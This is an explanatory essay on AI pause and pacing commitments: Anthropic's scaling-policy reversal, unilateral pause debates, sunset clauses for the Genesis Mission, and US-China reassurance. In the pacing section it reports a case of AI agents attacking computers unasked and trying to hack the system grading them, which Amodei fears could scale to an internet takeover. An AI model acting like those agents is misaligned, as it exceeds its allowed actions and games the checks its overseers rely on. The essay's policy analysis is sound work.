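There is little sign that the pledge scared away staff, and some critics think it attracted them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, argued that Anthropic had used it to recruit people worried about safety. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that it had "definitely played some role", though he thought that talk of not pushing AI capabilities forward had mattered more. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long criticism of the reversal by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes both men. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought it plausible that the pledge had helped to raise money from safety-conscious investors, but he could not confirm this and Thomas would not comment.

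By early 2026 Anthropic was arguably ahead of its competitors, so the pledge had not left it short of money or talent. But investors may have doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, since the policy had an exception for competitors and the board could rewrite it. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can publish a trigger for pausing and still grow quickly, but it doesn't show how investors would respond if they expected the company to pause.

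Rivals copied the policy, at least on paper. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. The frameworks also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky writes that no government has come close to requiring companies to pause under stated conditions, and he doesn't believe any leading company would slow down much on its own because of such a policy. Competitors followed Anthropic in testing models and publishing documents, which burdened them far less than stopping would have.

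Karnofsky says he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal. He wanted the policy to push companies to improve their safeguards, and it had some success. Anthropic developed better ways to stop users from extracting help with chemical and biological weapons, and he believes it would not have reached the same standard without something like the policy. A pause trigger can evidently make a developer work harder to avoid a pause, provided the required safeguards are achievable.

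### The cost of breaking a promise

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit in February that the promise would not hold, since the alternative was to break it quietly later. He still calls it a broken promise. People chose jobs and decided how much to support Anthropic based partly on what its employees had told them about the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast.

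In Anthropic's defense, Karnofsky says that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he accepts that it was responsible for the impression that the commitment was binding. He also argues that outsiders should judge each change on its merits, because a rigid promise made in ignorance can force a company to do the wrong thing later. That approach is reasonable for a safety program, but it does little to reassure a rival, who needs to know what the company will do when stopping no longer looks attractive.

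Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's newer commitments are only statements of intent. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they lost less confidence when it dropped its pledge to do so, and they would rather Anthropic be honest about its limits than make a promise it would not keep. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more about their risks.

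Both views imply that the next company to make such a promise will need to offer more than its word. In the earlier example, a rival learned little from the stop clause because most insincere governments would adopt it too. A pause policy has the same weakness if the company's own board can rewrite it, as one board has now publicly done.

### From pausing to pacing

In a July 2026 letter, employees of frontier AI companies called for slower development. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to improve its models more slowly.

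Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers without being asked to and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

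Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The other two depend on competitors and governments, and he warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

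In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause, with its own staff judging when that was required. In 2026 it promised to give outside evaluators access, though it would still decide for itself whether to pause. The new promise is easier to keep because it slows progress little, and easier to check because the evaluators will notice if they are locked out. It would also make any later agreement to slow down more believable.

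Limits on the rate of progress, the second step, also require something to measure. Schelling's advice to tie commitments to something observable, even a stand-in, has a drawback here, because companies under pressure will find ways to improve their AI that the stand-in doesn't measure. A cap on computing power, for example, wouldn't account for better training methods. Measures closer to the real danger are harder to interpret, as Anthropic found with its tests for biological weapons.

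Under one popular version of pacing, a company would halt development whenever outside auditors found its safety argument for a model unconvincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the auditors would have to rely on disputed judgments while the industry pressed them to approve. He compares the plan to braking only when a car is near a cliff. Westover and Karnofsky agree that the evidence will be unclear, but Karnofsky concludes that there should be fewer binding triggers, while Westover thinks that waiting for the evidence would slow progress too late.

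### The dispute over stopping alone

None of these plans has a company stop alone. In the autumn of 2026, the writer Scott Alexander argued against people who wanted that in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that companies, or at least their worried employees, should stop building advanced AI now and tell the public why.

In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander wrote that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the companies that care most about safety. The dispute is about what those companies should do if both fail. Alexander wants to keep open a "plan C", in which they build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can and use the lead to make it safe before releasing it.

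The economics writer Nicholas Decker supports him in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), arguing that safety precautions take time and money that only a company with a lead can spare. Decker argues that if the leaders stopped, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. A company that hires software engineers sponsored his post, though he says this did not affect his views. His argument is strongest when the leading companies are more careful than the others and would use their lead to work on safety.

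Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, doubts that anyone should rely on this. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues that plan C amounts to the same thing as openly racing for dominance, because in both cases a group that believes itself to be the good guys speeds up to stay ahead of the bad ones. He grants that Alexander's reasons are better, but a competitor cannot see them. From outside, a careful company that is accelerating looks like any other, so a fearful rival has strong reason to speed up too.

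In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good moral reason to continue. He thinks that employees who resign and raise the alarm do have an effect. He also notes that the two camps differ less in practice than they appear to, since Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause.

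### Irving's conditional pause

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a conditional halt. One leading company announces that it has stopped research on making its models more capable. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. Its researchers move to safety work or to products. If other companies don't follow, it resumes training.

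This answers much of Decker's objection because it limits the time the company loses. A company that is six months ahead and gives the others three months to respond is still three months ahead when it resumes. Keeping its staff also lets it restart quickly. The plan suits a company with a comfortable lead, but one that is only weeks ahead would lose first place. An aggressive competitor could also easily keep training and wait for the pause to end. Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat any unilateral pause as an opportunity.

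Irving doesn't think it is easier to persuade a company to promise that it will pause if the others do, even though the promise requires nothing of the company until they act. To keep the promise, the company has to judge what its competitors are doing and how they would react to its own moves. The evidence for these judgments is ambiguous, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

A company might learn little by watching whether a competitor releases new models. Suppose, for illustration, that it thinks there is a 30% chance its main competitor has stopped training, and three months pass without a release. A competitor that had stopped would certainly release nothing, but one still training would also release nothing in 60% of cases, because new models take time. Out of 100 cases, 30 competitors have stopped and released nothing, and another 42 have released nothing but are still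 training. The chance that the competitor has stopped has therefore risen only from 30% to about 42% (30 out of 72).

If evaluators inside the competitor report a halt in 90% of cases where there is one and in 10% of cases where there isn't, a report of a halt raises the chance that the competitor has stopped to 79% (27 out of 34). Amodei's first step could make a conditional pause much more practical, though he presents it as a way to pace development, not to stop it.

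Under Irving's own plan, the company must still decide whether the others have followed, but only after it has paused for a while and they have seen it stop. If it waited for proof before pausing, it might never pause. It should say in advance what evidence would persuade it to stay paused. Otherwise its managers will be deciding what counts as enough just when they most want to resume.

### From companies to governments

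A government that pauses its AI program would face the same problem of evidence. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes something close to Irving's plan, but for a whole country. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and would resume, slowly, only if negotiations failed. Amodei had written the day before that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

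Unlike a company, a government can pass a law that stops every developer in the country at once, which removes much of what worried Anthropic. But the law doesn't stop developers abroad, so against them the government is in much the same position as a company that pauses alone.

A law is also harder to abandon quietly than a company policy. Anthropic's staff could read early discussions of a policy like version 3.0 from January 2025, more than a year before the public saw it. A legislature that wanted to repeal a termination trigger would normally have to debate and vote in public, which would give a rival some warning. A trigger set only by an executive order or an agency's internal rule would lack this advantage, since officials could change it about as easily as Anthropic's board changed its policy.

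Checking that a pause is being kept is harder between states than between companies. Companies in the same country can accept the same evaluators and take disputes to the same courts, but a government may regard a rival's inspectors as spies. Each government can use its own intelligence agencies instead, and large data centers are difficult to hide. It might learn whether a rival's machines were running, but would have much more trouble telling whether they were training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

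## National AI programs and how rival governments read them

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) requires the Department of Energy to build a single platform from its supercomputers, the government's scientific datasets and AI models. Scientists will use it to test hypotheses and automate experiments in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The same day, the Department of Energy (2025) announced a goal of doubling American research productivity within a decade. Trump said the country was in "a race for global technology dominance" and compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

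The order sets many deadlines but no end date. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. It must update the list every year and send the president a yearly report on the platform, its users, its results and its partnerships. Neither the update nor the report requires anyone to decide whether the mission should continue, and the order does not require the mission to stop in response to any danger. But the work depends on money from Congress, and any later president can revoke the order.

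Individual projects are much easier to end. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), a small project gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, with a go/no-go decision after six. Only a small fraction of these teams will move on to a larger award of roughly $6 million to $15 million over three years, and the other projects will end. Inside Government Contracts notes that the department may pay fixed amounts as teams complete milestones, which is how NASA paid for its commercial cargo spacecraft.

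### Money and partners in the first year

These terms did not deter applicants. The call for projects drew the largest response to any funding offer in the department's history, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department chose 278 projects involving 342 institutions, 157 of them companies, and kept the right to drop any project for any reason before signing. This is only weak evidence about attracting talent, though, because university researchers apply for most grants in their field and few of them had to leave a secure job to take part.

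Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and industry partners another $2.5 billion. The companies are contributing computing time, access to their models and similar help, which they could easily sell to someone else if the mission closed. They have therefore risked much less than a firm that builds a factory for a single customer.

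Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft would instead allow about $468 million for Genesis-related work across three offices. For now, the department is operating at the previous year's funding level under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026. In an interview that Wilkinson published 18 days before that date, Darío Gil, who leads the mission, called it "a decade-long endeavor".

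A rival shouldn't read too much into that date, because Congress often passes stopgap laws and usually renews them. The rejected request is more informative because it suggests that legislators do not yet share Gil's ambitions. Some scientists may not share them either. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to the mission.

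The US government's language about AI has become more ambitious than its spending. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced 12 larger awards, worth $159 million, in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The projects are mostly applied science, including a simulation of a fusion device, a bigger database of RNA structures and a system for mapping geothermal reservoirs. But a foreign official who read only the headline might think that Washington had started a crash program to build superintelligence. The headline may therefore leave other governments less reassured without making the US commitment any firmer.

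### The 2024 proposal for an AGI program

In November 2024, a year before Trump's order, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a different kind of program, one "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Washington Times, 2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on China. In its annual report, the commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive field. It wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI a "DX" rating, according to MeriTalk. This is the highest priority in defense procurement, and suppliers must fill such orders first.

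The recommendation set no expiry date, no milestone review and no danger that would trigger a stop, so the program would have ended on its own only if it succeeded. Multiyear contracts would have made it more expensive to cancel, though still possible. Under US procurement rules, the government usually pays a charge, up to a set maximum, if it cancels the remaining years of such a contract. That charge would have constrained the government and given companies some protection.

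A rival would have had little reason for restraint, because nothing it did could have stopped this program. The Genesis Mission borrowed the Manhattan Project comparison but did not adopt AGI as its goal. Its lack of a clause saying when it would end is therefore less alarming, since a rival can tolerate American advances in areas such as fusion simulation.

### Warnings that a crash program would provoke rivals

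Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would try to stop a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, because a country that alone had superintelligence might be able to disarm or dominate the others. They might begin with spying, then bribe insiders to sabotage the training of a model, launch a cyberattack on a data center's power supply, and finally bomb the data center. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubted that a large project could be hidden from rivals, because its data centers would be visible from space.

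Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman give a similar warning in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that a government races to superintelligence because it expects a decisive military advantage and assumes that its rivals understand this too. But if both assumptions are true, the rivals have reason to go to war to stop it from getting there. Racing also leaves less time to learn how to control the system, and a government that did control it could become too powerful for its own citizens. Katzke and Futerman think the two sides are in something close to an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

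Experts disagree about how likely an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his coauthors at the high end of a wide range of estimates, and researchers led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. A saboteur would need to know how close the project was to success, and misjudging this might start a nuclear war. Someone who expects AI to bring gradual gains, with no moment when one side wins, can reject both the case for the crash program and the warning against it.

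An end date could make the rival less likely to attack, an effect that critics of sunsets tend to overlook. Suppose the rival would lose 20 by attacking and 100 if America came to dominate. If it sees a 40% chance that the program will lead to domination, it expects to lose 40 by waiting, so it attacks. If the program will probably close before it gets that far, the chance might fall to 15%. The rival then expects to lose only 15 by waiting, so it waits. Trying to outlast a program looks worse than settling, but it is far better than bombing a data center.

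An end date could also backfire, because managers may hurry to finish before their authority runs out. The last year would then be the most dangerous, and a rival that expected this would have a reason to strike before that year began.

### The case for firm commitment

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the strongest recent argument for a program that will not stop. Like Decker, he thinks only a comfortable lead leaves time for safety work. He also thinks the lead would make a deal possible. Once China saw that it was going to lose, the United States could offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise to leave it alone, and China would have no better option than to accept.

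A sunset clause would undercut this offer because China could wait for the program to expire. NATO's missile deployment in Europe gives the argument some support, since the Soviet Union returned to the talks while the missiles were still arriving.

When a rival realizes it is about to lose, Aschenbrenner expects it to give in, while Hendrycks and his coauthors expect it to attack. The rival will sign a deal only if it believes the winner will keep its word afterwards, when nobody can force the winner to. The Soviet Union did not have to take that risk, because it still had thousands of nuclear weapons after it gave up its medium-range missiles.

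People who favor leverage want a strong program because it gives the rival a reason to seek a deal, while people who favor mutual restraint want a visible way to stop because it gives the rival a reason to think the deal is safe. If Katzke and Futerman are right that both sides would prefer to hold back, more pressure adds little and may frighten the rival into hurrying. If the rival is racing because it hopes to win, a way to stop mostly encourages it to keep racing. A government that doesn't know which rival it faces would want a program that continues by default but that it can lawfully halt in exchange for concessions.

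### Sunk costs and the promise of restraint

Patell and Guest study the hardest case of the bargain's second half, in which a country that AI has made strong enough to dominate the others promises restraint. They do not discuss sunset clauses, so what follows about sunsets is an inference from their analysis.

In this model, as in the earlier example of the stop clause, the rival cannot tell a restrained state from an aggressive one and must decide whether to attack before the state gains its advantage. Suppose each side would lose 20 in an attack, and domination is worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained state would give up as much as 20 to make a gesture that convinced the rival not to attack. An aggressive state would give up as much as 120, because the gesture would also give it the chance to dominate. The aggressive state would therefore make any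 gesture that the restrained state would make, so the rival learns nothing from seeing one.

A sunset clause is open to the same objection. A government that signs one loses some efficiency and some goodwill among its partners, whatever it does later. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would accept those losses if the clause kept the rivals calm for five years.

A penalty that applies only if the state abuses its advantage works better. If an aggressive state would lose more than 100 by dominating its rival, it does better to leave the rival alone, so the rival no longer needs to know what kind of state it is dealing with. Reducible costs can have this effect if the state recovers them only through good behavior. A sunset clause on its own carries no such penalty, because a government can defeat the clause's purpose by renewing the program every time and lose only its reputation.

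### When power or intentions change

A promise a state makes today has to hold even after the state has become far stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A $100 billion fine might restrain the United States now but seem trivial if AI had multiplied the size of its economy. Foreign disapproval would also matter less to a country that no longer needed foreign partners.

A sunset clause may end a program too late to reassure a rival. If a five-year program makes the decisive advance in its fourth year, the clause closes it a year after the advance. The trained models will still exist, and so will any weapons they helped design. An end date therefore reassures a rival only if the rival expects the advance to come after that date. A termination trigger tied to the models' capabilities avoids this weakness, provided that someone can measure those capabilities.

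The type shift problem is that intentions can change too. A new government may take office, or the same leaders may come to want dominance once it is within reach. In the model, a rival refrains from attacking only if the chance of such a change is no greater than its loss from attacking divided by its loss from being dominated. With losses of 20 and 100, the limit is 20%. If the rival sees a 25% chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive, it attacks even if it fully believes the government's present promise.

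Any five-year American program will span at least one presidential election, and a new president can ask Congress to repeal the sunset or renew the program. Renewal is more likely because it looks ordinary. A sunset still offers some protection, because an aggressive successor would need a majority in Congress to continue the program, rather than opponents needing one to stop it. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force for a similar reason.

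A built-in stop can easily fail to cover the activity it was meant to limit. One bill to reform American war powers covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled attack might not meet both conditions. A sunset that ended a program by name would leave a similar gap if the government could move the work to another agency.

### Putting something valuable in escrow

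The most direct way to build a reducible cost is escrow, in which a third party holds assets and returns them only if the owner keeps its promise. For example, the United States might keep AI chips in another country. Patell and Guest see difficulties with the release date, the amount and the risk of theft.

If the third party returns the assets on a fixed date, such as the day a government's AI program is due to end, an aggressive state can wait until then and attack the next day. It would be safer to hold the assets until some years after AI systems reach a stated level of ability, which would give the rival time to catch up or negotiate.

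The right amount is hard to set, because a sum large enough to restrain a superpower is probably too large for its legislature to approve. Patell and Guest speculate about using things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. A state strong enough to dominate its rival might also be strong enough to take its property back. The host could destroy the assets as soon as an attack began, so the aggressor would have to strike both countries at once. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to agree to any of this today.

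### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

A rival is less likely to attack if it doubts that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that the United States would use it to dominate others. It will attack only if all three together seem likely enough.

Suppose the rival puts the first chance at 60%, the second at 80% and the third at 50%. Multiplied together, they give a 24% chance of being dominated, slightly above the 20% limit in the example. A sunset clause that made the program less likely to finish, cutting the second chance to 60%, would lower the total to 18%, and the rival would hold back. If the rival had been certain of the first two, it would have seen a 50% chance of being dominated, and the same clause would not have brought that below the limit.

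The rival may also expect an American advantage to be temporary. In that case the United States only needs to promise restraint until others catch up. A weak signal can therefore be worth sending early, while the technology's power is still very uncertain. The signal becomes less useful as that power becomes clearer, which is also when governments are most likely to think of sending it.

### How China reads American programs, and the reverse

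How China would respond to an American sunset depends on what its government wants, and the public evidence points to an ambitious program to spread AI through the economy. In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aimed for more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan emphasized using AI in factories, science and public services. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, do aim for AGI. But a government that mainly wants AI throughout its economy will push ahead regardless of what the United States does, so an American sunset would hardly affect it. Official plans can leave out secret work, however, and this one predates the rapid advances of 2026.

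The U.S. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China deliberately distributes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make other countries dependent on them. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is correct, China can follow at low cost, which makes waiting more attractive. But China would also slow down if every American developer stopped, so a national halt would give it less of an advantage than it seems. The committee was arguing for American action, however, and may have underestimated what Chinese laboratories can do on their own.

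Chinese observers have their own reasons to suspect American motives. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), covers a report by the commission that had proposed the AGI program. The commission had warned that China was treating data as a national asset and might gain an advantage in AI. Guancha called the commission hawkish and accused it of hype.

A delegation from the commission had visited China in late July, for the first time in seven years, and its vice chairman complained that it could not get many of the meetings it wanted. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, told reporters that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. Letting executives of leading technology companies speak frankly to its members would be risky and bring little benefit.

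Even a proposal that never becomes law may affect how a rival reads American policy. The commission cannot spend money or commit the government to anything, but Beijing may take its call for a race to AGI as evidence of American intentions if it sees the commission as part of the policy process. The commission's report also came at an especially awkward time in 2024, three days after President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Beijing would have to weigh a stop clause in one American program against mixed messages like these.

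### The talks of 2026 and a possible pacing deal

The United States and China talked more in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account stressed keeping AI under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

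An unwritten promise is easy to make or break. Patell and Guest still see some value in regular talks. The talks let each side notice when the other's aims are changing, which helps with the type shift problem, and give officials a place to negotiate something stronger. The incident channel could also make a termination trigger more useful. If an accident forced an American program to stop, Beijing would need to learn quickly that the halt was genuine and what caused it.

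The last step in Amodei's pacing plan is a deal between the United States and China to slow the most advanced AI. The president would need legal authority to limit the leading American companies, and China would need a way to check that they had complied. The United States would want the same limits and checks for Chinese developers. It could not offer to end the Genesis Mission instead, because that would slow research on fusion and RNA while the leading companies went on training new models.

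In such a deal, the sunset could apply to the limits instead of the program. A law could cap the growth of the largest training runs for six months at a time, with the cap lapsing unless the president certified that China was keeping to its own cap. American legislators would not have to fear getting trapped in a one-sided halt, and China would know exactly what it had to do to keep the American cap in place. NATO's 1979 missile decision had a similar structure. But six months may be too short for inspectors to reach confident conclusions.

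### Private companies, hidden work and the speed of progress

The supersonic airliner project ended when Congress stopped paying for it, because no company would build one alone. By contrast, if the Genesis Mission closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing, so a rival that had waited for the program to end would gain very little. The closure would also do very little to reassure the rival, particularly if it saw the companies as part of the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military scholars consistently treated Google DeepMind's success with AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

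Both sides of the debate tend to overrate the clause for ending a government program. The clause would matter much more if it also bound private developers, or if the government took over the leading laboratories, as the Manhattan Project comparison suggests.

Secret AI development limits the value of any stop. To trust an American halt, a rival would need to know that the systems it can see are not dangerous and that no others exist. The second is much harder to establish because it means ruling out secret data centers anywhere in a very large country. Even a model that inspectors have approved may not stay safe, because anyone who has its weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

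American law also lets the government hide such work. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology in special access programs, and for some of these the secretary of defense can limit reporting to a handful of people in Congress. A public AI program could reach its sunset date and continue inside a special access program. Patell and Guest suggest barring such limits on reporting for weapons derived from AI, though they warn that rivals might take the rule itself as a sign that the weapons were coming.

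AI advances quickly compared with how often governments review and fund it. The Genesis Mission reports once a year, its large awards last three years, and Congress votes on its money annually. If, for illustration, the relevant capabilities doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold between annual reports and double 15 times over a five-year program. Legislators who set that program's expiry date would have had almost no idea what it would be able to do by the time it ended.

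If AI advanced quickly, reviews tied to progress, like some of the tests in Anthropic's 2023 policy, would work better than reviews tied to dates. A government could make its program's next stage depend on a review whenever its models passed a stated level, however soon that happened.

Fast progress also means a rival loses more by waiting, because an AI laboratory that slowed down for a year would fall several generations behind. The fast pace gives a government that halts less time to find out whether its rival has halted too. If inspectors need six months to be sure, and the rival's models double in ability every four months, a rival that cheats will have nearly tripled its capabilities before anyone can prove it.
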